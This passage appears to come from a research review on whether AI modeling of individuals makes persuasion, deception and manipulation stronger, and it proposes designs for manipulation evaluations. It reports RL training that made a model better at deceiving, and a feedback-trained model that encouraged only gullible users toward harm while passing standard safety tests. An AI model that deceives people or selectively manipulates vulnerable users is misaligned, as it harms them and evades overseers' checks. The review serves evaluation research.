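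Arguments like these depend on knowing what tends to move people, such as worries about waste or children's health, but they don't require a model of one particular listener. A language model can learn what moves people from its training text. Either o3 lacked a model of the individual listener or it didn't need one. Its success fits well with a good model of people in general, much as a chess program can exploit an unfamiliar player by playing for the mistakes people usually make.

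### Training a language model to deceive

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Along*, studied a harder target. In their game, an attacker tries to learn private information, such as which team Diana works on. A defender that knows the answer tries to make the attacker believe a false one. Both players are language models, and no people were deceived.

Both sides know that the company is split into divisions, which contain departments, which contain teams. At the start, the attacker may know nothing about Diana, only her division, or both her division and her department, and the defender doesn't know which. If the defender names a department that contradicts what the attacker already knows, the attacker becomes suspicious. The attacker keeps a trust score that starts at 5 and ends the conversation if it reaches zero. The defender wins if the attacker leaves satisfied with a wrong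 answer and has learned nothing new that is true.

A good defender therefore finds out what the attacker knows and tells a lie that fits it. In one failed attempt, the attacker knew that a woman called Olivia worked in the applied science department, but the defender said she worked in a different one. The attacker said it had been under a different impression, which was a strong hint, but the defender kept adding details to the same story and the attacker saw through it.

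The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. They rewarded one version for deceiving the attacker and another only for correctly estimating what the attacker knew at the start, whether or not the deception worked. A third version could earn both rewards.

| Defender | Deceived attackers with some knowledge | Correctly judged what the attacker knew |
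|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, instructions only | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for deception | 34% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for accurate estimates | 41% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for both | 42% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, instructions only | 27% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, instructions only | 34% | 49% |

*The last column also includes attackers who knew nothing about the person.*

Rewarding only accurate estimates tripled the rate of successful deception, and rewarding only deception improved the estimates. Both effects also appeared in a second small model, Ministral 3, where the reward for accurate estimates raised deception from 12% to 63%. This is the best evidence so far that training a system to model others can make it better at deceiving them.

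However, all the trained defenders had instructions to mislead the attacker, so the training improved an ability but didn't supply the goal. The modeling was also narrow. The attacker's knowledge took one of three forms, each about equally common, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The untrained model did hardly better, at 36%.

The instructions included some advice on strategy, which may have influenced the results. When Xiao and colleagues removed the advice and repeated the training, the reward for accurate estimates raised accuracy only from 26% to 29% and overall deception only from 28% to 35%. Rewarding deception raised both more. The effects were in the same direction as before, but their size depends on the setup.

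### How much does the correlation of 0.92 mean?

Xiao and colleagues also tested their defenders against three other kinds of attacker: one that re-asked its questions from different angles, one that knew about common tricks, and one that bluffed about what it knew. Across the three kinds, the correlation between the defenders' accuracy and their success at deceiving attackers who had some knowledge averaged 0.92.

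Each of these correlations comes from only six defenders, five of which were versions of Qwen3-14B with different training or none. Training on this game should improve both scores, so the correlations add little evidence beyond the comparison of rewards. They don't show that a general test of theory of mind would predict deception in unrelated models.

A simpler experiment is more convincing. The researchers told the untrained Qwen model exactly what the attacker knew and changed nothing else. Qwen's success against attackers with some knowledge rose from 17% to 59%. With the same change, Gemini 3 Pro's overall success rose from 59% to 99%. Since this involved no training, the improvement can't come from practice at the game or from longer conversations in training. It came from correct information about the target's mind, which these models had lacked.

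Too much attention to the target's mind can also hinder deception. When Xiao and colleagues extended the training on accurate estimates by half, the defender mostly asked questions. It judged the attacker's knowledge correctly 51% of the time, but its overall rate of deception fell to 26%, below the untrained model's 36%.

Even the normal amount of this training made the model worse at deceiving attackers who knew nothing. The overall averages imply that the untrained model deceived more than three quarters of them, and that training on accurate estimates reduced this to about half. An attacker with no knowledge will accept almost any plausible team, so a simple lie is enough, and a defender that keeps probing only uses up the attacker's trust. Modeling did help when the attacker knew something that could contradict a lie.

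### Which targets does a persuader need to model?

The two studies' results are more alike than their headlines. In both, the target was hard to influence without the right information. Showing o3 the target's mental state raised its success against the rational bot from 6% to 65%, and the same kind of help raised Qwen's success against an attacker with some knowledge from 17% to 59%. The main difference is that o3 was also tested on humans, whom it persuaded much more easily, while Xiao and colleagues didn't test human targets.

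Rhetoric is one likely reason for the difference. The rational bot responded only to relevant facts, so a persuader had to find out which facts were relevant. The attacker compared each answer with what it already knew, so a confident tone couldn't make up for a contradiction. But people can change their minds because an argument is fluent or because it makes them care more about something, so a persuader can be poor at one method and still succeed.

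Whether the target volunteers information matters too. The bot answered questions but volunteered nothing, and the attacker had reasons to conceal what it knew. Most people in an online chat are more open. When a target says what she wants, even a persuader who wouldn't have asked can use that information. A low score on a test with a target that volunteers nothing could therefore understate what a model would learn from an ordinary conversation.

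Finally, false statements work better when the target can't check them. In an early version of their game, Xiao and colleagues didn't give the two sides a shared list of divisions, departments and teams, so the defender could invent anything. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived the attacker every time, without special training. The targets who heard o3's invented figures were in a similar position. People are also generally poor at detecting deception, according to research cited in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, which also cites a theory that people assume by default that others are telling the truth.

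If this account is right, a system that models individuals badly could still mislead trusting people about subjects they don't know well. Better modeling would matter most against people who are guarded or well informed, such as an employee trained to recognize fraud. Under this account, o3's advantage over human persuaders would also shrink if targets could look up its claims, but none of these experiments tested that. A suspicious language model with a numerical trust score is also only a rough stand-in for a suspicious person.

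More capable attackers weren't harder to deceive. When GPT-5.4 played the attacker in place of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, the untrained Qwen model's overall success rate at deceiving it rose from 36% to 51%. Telling the attacker to bluff about its own knowledge was a better defense, and cut Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 34% to 21% against attackers with some knowledge. Knowledge that a target can use to check claims, and a willingness to hide what it knows, seem to protect it more than intelligence does.

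### Teaching children about minds leads them to lie

Psychologists have tested the same idea in children, who mostly learn to deceive at around the age when they come to understand that other people can have false beliefs. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested whether that understanding causes children to lie. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, they began with 42 three-year-olds who had never lied in a hide-and-seek game where they could win a sticker by misleading an adult about where it was.

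Some of the children then received training about mental states, such as what it means to believe something false, while the others learned about physical concepts. Afterwards, the children who had learned about minds lied in about six rounds out of ten, while the others lied in fewer than two, as Jefferson Public Radio (2015) reports. The effect lasted more than a month. Ding and others later found that learning to deceive in the game also improved children's theory of mind.

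This closely resembles what Xiao and colleagues found in language models, including the influence in both directions. The motive was again present from the start, since every child could win stickers by lying. The training added an understanding of how to do it. Three-year-olds are just beginning to acquire this understanding, so a little training can take them from none to some. Going from good to excellent could have a much smaller effect.

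A similar effect appears in older children, who told kind lies. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, studied 66 children aged 9 and 10 who had told the truth about a disappointing gift. Half of them spent four sessions discussing stories about misunderstandings, persuasion and bluffs. Two weeks later, these children were more likely than the others to pretend that they liked such a gift. After six months the difference was gone. A single student teacher taught each group, so the teachers may account for some of the difference. Although these lies were kind, the understanding of minds that helps a child spare someone's feelings could also help a child cheat.

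Outside training experiments, the connection between children's theory of mind and their lying is weak. *Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of 0.23, so differences in theory of mind account for only about 5% of the variation in lying. Another meta-analysis, of 47 papers, found a correlation of 0.17. It also found a correlation of 0.13 between lying and executive function, a group of abilities that includes self-control and working memory.

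The children's results contrast with the 0.92 from the language model study, where the belief test asked about exactly the knowledge on which the deception depended, in the same conversation. The children's tests and lies came from many different situations, which is more like using a general test of modeling to predict manipulation in the real world.

Lee and Imuta found the strongest link for keeping up a lie under further questioning, and the weakest for lying spontaneously. To keep up a lie, the liar has to remember what the other person knows and avoid contradictions. The deceiver had to do the same against the attacker with partial knowledge. Telling a single unprompted lie to someone who won't check it requires much less.

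The kind of theory of mind may matter as well. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 preschoolers three times, about four months apart. Children who better understood that people want different things, and that people know only what they have had a chance to learn, went on to lie more. So did children with better self-control. Understanding false beliefs, the skill that the best-known theory-of-mind tests measure, didn't predict later lying. In MindGames, too, a persuader needs to know what the target wants and knows, and a model could pass every false-belief test and still not ask the target about either.

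Nearly all adults have these basic skills, so evidence about how children acquire them can't show that the adults who are best at reading minds are the best manipulators. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* argues that dishonesty requires theory of mind, because a liar has to infer what the other person already knows and expects to hear. Its evidence includes a meta-analysis of 24 brain-imaging studies, which links deception to the mental processes people use in dealing with others. Such studies can show that people think about their victims when they lie, but not that thinking about them more skillfully makes the lie succeed. Adults also vary a great deal in their willingness to lie, since some tell the truth and others lie regardless of what they stand to gain or lose.

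## Does knowing who someone is make AI persuasion stronger?

A persuader usually has to work out what kind of person they are dealing with, but researchers can tell a language model someone's age, politics or personality. This description serves as a model of that person, so its effect on persuasion shows how much such a model helps. Chess researchers have built models of individual players without testing whether they help a program beat those players, but persuasion researchers have run the equivalent test many times.

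### What an individual model could add

Let $u_i(m)$ be how far message $m$ moves person $i$ toward the persuader's view. With only a population model, the persuader does best to send all $N$ people the message that works best on average. With a perfect individual model, she can pick the best message for each person. Her gain from the individual model is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_m u_i(m) \;-\; \max_m \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i(m)$$

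Suppose a city wants support for a new tram line. An argument about traffic moves half the residents by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and an argument about clean air moves them by 8. For the other half, the effects are reversed. Using either argument for everyone moves residents by 9 points on average, while showing each resident the more effective one moves them by 10, a gain of only 1 point. If the effects were 14 and 4 points instead, a single argument would still average 9, but matching would gain 5.

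The value of an individual model therefore depends on how differently people respond and how well the data sorts them. If the city's data put people in the right group only 70% of the time, matching in the first example would average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, and the gain would shrink by more than half.

### Six facts about a debate opponent

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for ten minutes against GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the 600 debates, one side received six facts about its opponent: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the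 proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without them | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Person with the six facts | −16% | −42% to +23% |

*Compared with debating a person who had no such facts.*

The headline result of 81% combines the effect of the personal facts with GPT-4's general skill at arguing. To isolate the effect of the facts, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without them. Its odds were about 49% higher with them. The article originally reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In an *Author Correction* (2026), the researchers changed the p-value to 0.07 and gave an interval from −3% to +128%. They now say that the comparison can't establish on its own that personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive.

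GPT-4's lead over human opponents is also poor evidence that it made good use of personal facts, because the human opponents were easy to beat. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, people who debated another person ended up 0.22 points further from that person's view. They may have talked themselves into the side they had to argue. GPT-4 with personal facts moved people 0.14 points toward its view, a difference of 0.36 points, or 9% of the scale's range. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar lead over ordinary people, 8.2 points out of 100, for an AI system whose prompt emphasized giving information.

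### A much larger experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information:

- putting the person's initial opinion, and their own explanation of it, into the model's instructions
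- training the model on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts
- training a second model to predict, from all this information, which of several possible replies would persuade the person most

On average, personal information added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. No method in any experiment added more than 1 point.

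| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A prompt that emphasizes facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, in models their developers had already refined | 0.6 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a written message from it | 2.9 |
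| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |

All the other changes increased persuasion more than personal information did, though one of them only slightly. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points per claim. By this measure, knowing who someone was helped about as much as making one or two extra claims. The claims didn't have to be true. When the prompt emphasized facts and evidence, the later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under another prompt.

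On a 100-point scale, Salvi and colleagues' odds convert roughly to a gain of about 6 points from personal facts, with an interval from about 0 to 12. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a gain of 0.43 points, which is just inside this interval. So the two studies don't contradict each other, but Hackenburg and colleagues' study is larger and far more precise.

### Trials from 2026

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed participants social media posts for six cancer charities and let them give each charity part of a ten-cent bonus. People and GPT-4.5 wrote the posts, which were either generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone with the opposite profile.

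In the first study, with 658 people, matching posts raised no more money than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, matching posts received 13.7% of the bonus, generic posts 11.1% and mismatched posts 11.0%. Readers in the second study rated GPT-4.5's matching and generic posts as equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7) and its mismatched posts as less persuasive (4.55).

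Tailoring can also backfire when the information about the person is accurate. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people about a flood barrier in an invented city. After reading the experts' view, participants chatted with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant gave everyone the same arguments, but for half the participants it explained them with references to the person's work, studies or hobbies. These references reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100 when its tone was neutral. They increased the effect by about 4 points when its tone was warm, but that increase may be due to chance.

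| Trial | What the persuader knew | Gain from knowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | About 6, but anywhere from 0 to 12 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | 0.4 |
| Caffier and colleagues, first study | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | No clear gain |
| Caffier and colleagues, second study | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | 2.6 |
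| Yazan and colleagues, neutral tone | Work, studies, hobbies | −7 |
| Yazan and colleagues, warm tone | Work, studies, hobbies | 4, possibly chance |

*Percentage of the range of the scale, or of the bonus in the donation studies.*

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* describes a real advertising test on Meta's platforms in which three language models wrote personalized ads for four demographic groups. These ads didn't get significantly more engagement than generic ones.

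### Why the results differ

Some personal facts are of little use in predicting what will persuade someone. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) matched messages to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages were significantly more influential than unmatched ones. Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring a message to someone's age or gender shouldn't help if that person doesn't consider it important. But this can't fully explain why personalization sometimes adds little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own reasons for their opinions, which should be more useful than demographics or personality, and still found only a small gain.

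The answer also depends on how persuasion is measured. Some of Matz and colleagues' results are about how persuasive people found a message, which is easier to change than their beliefs or behavior. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

Even a model that starts a conversation with no personal information soon gets some. People in the MindGames experiments volunteered what they cared about, and the conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted seven turns on average. Choosing the right claim also matters less when a model can make 25 of them. In the debates, GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing well may have mattered more.

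The topic may also matter. GPT-4 with personal facts had a clear lead over human debaters on topics where people held weak or moderate opinions. On topics where people held strong opinions, the estimated lead was smaller and not statistically significant.

Some studies cannot show whether personalization makes AI more persuasive because they did not include untailored conversations for comparison. Yazan and colleagues point to three experiments on political persuasion by Lin and others in which every chatbot tailored its answers. An analysis of the conversations identified personalization as the most effective strategy, but when the researchers added a group with untailored answers in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference between tailored and untailored answers. A well-known experiment in which GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories also lacked untailored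 conversations.

A persuader who used personal information perfectly could never do worse for having it, since she could ignore it when it didn't help. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, argues on similar grounds that researchers should ask which kinds of personalization help and by how much, rather than whether it can help at all. The trials measure how much some facts helped a particular model with particular instructions, and a better persuader might get more out of the same facts. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, make this point about their own earlier study, which found no benefit from demographic tailoring with one model and one style of prompt. The later experiments with trained models make it less likely that using such facts better would make AI much more persuasive, at least for political opinions.

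### Choosing whom to manipulate

Modeling people individually can help a manipulator choose whom to target as well as what to say. Even if a trick works on very few people, a system that can recognize those people can use it only on them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce this behavior without anyone intending it. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The training made the model more likely to give replies that got a thumbs-up and less likely to give those that got a thumbs-down.

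In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Short descriptions hinted at which users were which, presenting some as independent and others as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the gullible users and give the others appropriate advice. This happened even when only 2% of users were gullible, and also when the descriptions didn't say outright that they were.

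This happens because a model can earn more reward by telling users apart. If 2% of users reward encouragement and 98% reward good advice, a model that always gives good advice pleases 98% of them, while one that distinguishes the two groups can please everyone. Its picture of each user can be very crude, since it only has to sort them into two groups. The deceivers that Xiao and colleagues trained were instructed to mislead, but here training gave the model both the incentive to mislead and the skill to do it.

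The manipulation was hard to detect and remove:

- When only 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).
- Adding safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior.
- Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of making them.

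The users were simulated, and an AI rarely gets a description of a real person that suggests how gullible they are. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Hackenburg and colleagues later trained a model on 56,283 conversations with real people and used it to choose persuasive replies. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, though their claims were also slightly less accurate. Optimizing for people's reactions therefore works outside simulations, but the gain is an average over all participants, so it doesn't show whether some were much easier to influence.

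*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to act kindly in conflicts with others. In the paper's own trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had the person's answers to a long survey, and others started afresh each day. Repeated use did more than personalization to change how close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was. But these chatbots weren't trained with rewards for exploiting people, so the trial doesn't test the danger that Williams and colleagues described.

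### How an average can hide a large effect

Suppose personal information makes no difference to 98% of people but lets a system move the other 2% by an extra 20 points out of 100. The average gain is

$$0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 20 = 0.4$$

This is almost exactly the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Their result isn't evidence for or against the existence of such a group, because a gain of 0.4 points for everybody would produce the same average.

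A small trial would probably miss the effect altogether. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each of two groups needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the changes in opinion. If $\sigma$ is 25 points, the numbers are as follows:

| Participants | Average gain | People needed in each group |
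|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.4 | About 61,000 |
| Only the vulnerable 2% | 20 | About 25 |

Finding 50 vulnerable people would require screening about 2,500, which is still far fewer than 122,000. But the researchers would first need to know what makes people vulnerable.

Averages can also hide effects in opposite directions. In the trial by Yazan and colleagues, when the assistant used a neutral tone and referred to people's backgrounds, about 44% of participants lost confidence in the experts and about a third gained some. Part of this variation comes from people answering the same question differently the second time, and the average can't show how much.

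Training on user feedback doesn't require anyone to identify the vulnerable group in advance. Among a million rated conversations, 20,000 would come from the vulnerable 2%. Those conversations could be enough for a model to learn what works on them, even if the average rating hardly changed.

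## How could tests of opponent modeling improve evaluations of manipulation?

Evaluations of manipulation measure how often an AI model uses manipulative tactics, or how much it changes what people believe and do. They don't measure how much of its influence comes from modeling the person it is talking to. Evaluators could adapt the methods game researchers use to isolate the effect of opponent modeling.

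### What AI companies have agreed to test

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough to make severe harm more likely. The definition contains no numbers, and the company calls it exploratory.

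Google DeepMind tests each new frontier model before its first public release. It also sets alert thresholds, which should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches that level, the company can release the model only after reviewing a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards such as monitoring and user verification have made the remaining risk acceptable. The company recommends less security for such a model than for one that greatly speeds up AI research, partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly.

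The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code and the EU's AI Act define such manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm, so any test has to rely on milder effects.

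By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. It now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of persuasion's dangers needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely instead on its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

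Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this change. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion as a "research category," OpenAI's label for risks it needs to study more before it can track them. OpenAI said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are, but outside the framework a worrying result doesn't automatically hold up a release.

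OpenAI brought back harmful manipulation in 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI believes monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. Its position could still change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

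### What the existing tests measure

King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, with the methods of Akbulut and colleagues. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided money between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. Some then read cards with one-sided arguments, while others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

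The researchers gave the model the same hidden goal in two versions of the study, but told it to use manipulative tactics in only one. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it wasn't, yet on most measures people's beliefs and behavior changed about as much in both versions.

This design measures how much more a conversation achieves than a set of cards, but not why. The model might have done better than the cards because it answered questions, had more facts to draw on, or worked out what each person cared about. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalized techniques to future research.

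*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced human participants with a language model. Thirteen models gave advice on matters such as purchases and career choices in 1,000 scenarios, each with four turns of conversation. GPT-4o always played the user, with an assigned personality and psychological weaknesses. A second copy of GPT-4o read the conversation and the adviser's private reasoning, then scored each of 15 manipulative tactics from 0 to 10 and rated how well the simulated user resisted.

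| Study | Target | What the model does | What happens to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 people | Share of replies with any of eight tactics | Changes in belief, and willingness to sign, pay or invest |
| Yue and colleagues | GPT-4o playing a user | Strength of 15 tactics | Resistance, as judged by GPT-4o |
| Smith and colleagues | 488 people | Tactics and hidden incentives, flagged during the chat | Change in belief, with and without the flags |

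A test like CogManip is practical to repeat for every new model, while a human study takes thousands of participants. But it mostly measures propensity to manipulate, so a model that manipulates often but clumsily could score higher than one that does so rarely but skillfully.

### What games could add

Game researchers measure exploitation by comparing a player's winnings with what it would have won by ignoring its opponent. The equivalent baseline in a persuasion test is the same model arguing with the same instructions and amount of time but no information about the listener. Only the gain over that baseline is evidence that the model exploits what it knows about the listener.

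The AlphaExploitem paper measured this gain by masking the agent's record of past hands. A company could run a similar test on a chat assistant that remembers earlier conversations. It could switch the memory off for a random half of the users who volunteer for a study, then compare how often the two halves follow the assistant's recommendations. This test would also fit OpenAI's preference for monitoring models after release.

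Poker also shows why tests should include unfamiliar opponents, since strategies designed to exploit one program usually lost to others. When Akbulut and colleagues compared participants in India with those in the UK and the US, people's responses differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons. An evaluator should therefore hold back some groups of people and some topics until the final test. A model that manipulates better when given information about an unfamiliar kind of person is more worrying than one that has learned a few tricks for a familiar group.

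Finally, a game records what both players earn. LOLA and M-FOS each steered a naive learner toward cooperating, but only M-FOS left it worse off. A test that measured only the change in behavior might have rated the two programs alike. Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people moved toward the model's side, but moving that way isn't always bad for them. To find out whether participants end up worse off, an evaluator could assign them priorities and pay them according to how well their final choice fits those priorities, as the MindGames researchers did.

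### An illustrative design with swapped profiles

This experiment is hypothetical, and its results are invented. Participants choose between two phone plans. Each person receives a list of priorities, such as low cost or good coverage, and earns a bonus of up to $1 depending on how well the chosen plan fits them. The plans are complicated enough that the better one isn't obvious. An AI model tries to talk each person into the plan that earns them the smaller bonus, and the researchers explain this to the participants afterwards.

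Before the conversation, all participants fill in a questionnaire about what they worry about, whom they trust and how they make decisions. The answers form a profile. The researchers then assign people at random to four groups:

| What the person gets | Average shift toward the worse plan | Average bonus lost |
|---|---|---|
| A one-sided leaflet, no conversation | 3 | 2 cents |
| A conversation with a model that has no profile | 9 | 6 cents |
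| A conversation with a model that has someone else's profile | 8 | 5 cents |
| A conversation with a model that has their true profile | 11 | 6 cents |

*Invented numbers. Shifts are in points on a 100-point scale.*

Let $S$ stand for the average shift in a group. The total influence of the fully informed model, compared with the leaflet, is

$$S_{\text{true}} - S_{\text{leaflet}} = 11 - 3 = 8$$

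This total has two parts:

$$\underbrace{S_{\text{none}} - S_{\text{leaflet}}}_{6} \; + \; \underbrace{S_{\text{true}} - S_{\text{none}}}_{2}$$

The model would have had 6 of the 8 points of influence without knowing anything about the person in advance. The profile added 2.

In this example, swapping in someone else's profile slightly worsens the model's results, so the model must be using the facts themselves to gain those 2 points. If a profile helped only by making the model write at greater length or in a warmer tone, someone else's profile would help too.

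The difference between the two profile groups, 11 − 8 = 3, is larger than what a manipulator gains from personal data, however. Part of it comes from the damage done by wrong information, and a manipulator without a true profile would normally have no profile at all. If Caffier and colleagues had left the generic posts out of their first charity study, they would have credited personalization with a gain that came entirely from avoiding a mismatch.

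The true profile made the model more persuasive, but the last column shows that it didn't cost people any more money, which the shifts alone can't show. This could happen if the two plans paid almost the same for the extra people the model won over. In that case, the profile would have increased the model's influence without increasing its exploitation of the participants.

Even a model without a profile learns about a person while talking to her. The researchers could measure this by adding a fifth group, whose members receive arguments the model chose for somebody else, reworded just enough to fit the conversation. Suppose this group shifts by 7 points. Arguments that work on people in general would then account for 7 − 3 = 4 points of the total influence of 8, learning during the conversation for 9 − 7 = 2, and the profile for the other 2. Modeling the particular person, which covers the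 last two, would account for half of the model's influence. This estimate is probably a little high, because borrowed arguments also answer a person's questions less well.

Such a study would have to be large. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, it would need about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the total influence of 8 points, and about 2,450 per group for the same chance of detecting the 2 points from the profile. Four groups of the larger size would total 9,800 people, nearly as many as Akbulut and colleagues recruited for all nine of their studies. The researchers could recruit fewer people by having each person make several choices under different conditions.

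An average gain of 2 points could also include a much larger effect on a few people. Before the conversations begin, the researchers could have the model read the profiles and pick the 10% of participants it expects to influence most. If those people shift much further than the rest, the model can identify who is easier to manipulate, even if it can't tailor its arguments to them.

### General ability could explain both scores

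CogManip suggests that manipulation scores may rise with general ability. Four of the top five models on a public leaderboard of general quality were also the four most manipulative. The exception was GPT-5.4, which ranked second on the leaderboard. Yue and colleagues suggest that its training may have separated its ability from its behavior.

Suppose that across many models, modeling scores $M$ and manipulation scores $P$ have a correlation of 0.7, and that each has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability $G$. The correlation that remains between modeling and manipulation after allowing for general ability is

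$$r_{MP \cdot G} = \frac{r_{MP} - r_{MG}\, r_{PG}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{MG}^2)(1 - r_{PG}^2)}} = \frac{0.7 - 0.64}{0.36} \approx 0.17$$

An impressive correlation can therefore shrink to almost nothing. With only 13 models, as in CogManip, nobody could distinguish 0.17 from zero.

Swapping profiles avoids this problem because the same model, with the same general ability, argues in every group. Training experiments like the one by Xiao and colleagues help for a similar reason, although the training may improve other skills too. Comparisons between models are still useful for forecasting, but they are a poor way to test whether modeling causes the danger.

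### Skill at games may not carry over to conversation

People's levels of reasoning in one type of game barely predicted their levels in another, and manipulation seems to be just as specific. Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's success at manipulation in one of their three domains didn't predict its success in the others. The model was most effective with investments and least effective with health. If a test of manipulation about money can't predict manipulation about health, a rock-paper-scissors score is unlikely to predict either.

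Evaluators can reduce this gap by testing opponent modeling in the same conversations they use to test manipulation. After each turn, they could ask the model how the person would now rate the two phone plans and which argument she found most convincing, then compare its answers with hers. The model would get credit only for predicting her answers more accurately than the average response would. Evaluators could then check whether the model has more influence over the people it predicts well.

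The evaluator should ask a separate copy of the model these questions, and that copy should read the conversation but not take part in it. Asking the persuading model for predictions could change its behavior, as it did in the game that Sohail and colleagues tested.

Laboratory conversations also differ from real ones. Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities, funds and supplements in their study, and in the policy task they kept participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look up the charities. The experiment required this, but it made the model's claims harder to check. An evaluator could let half of the participants search the web. If the model influences that half much less than the other, its influence probably depended more on unchecked claims than on insight into the person.

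### Simulated people may not behave like people

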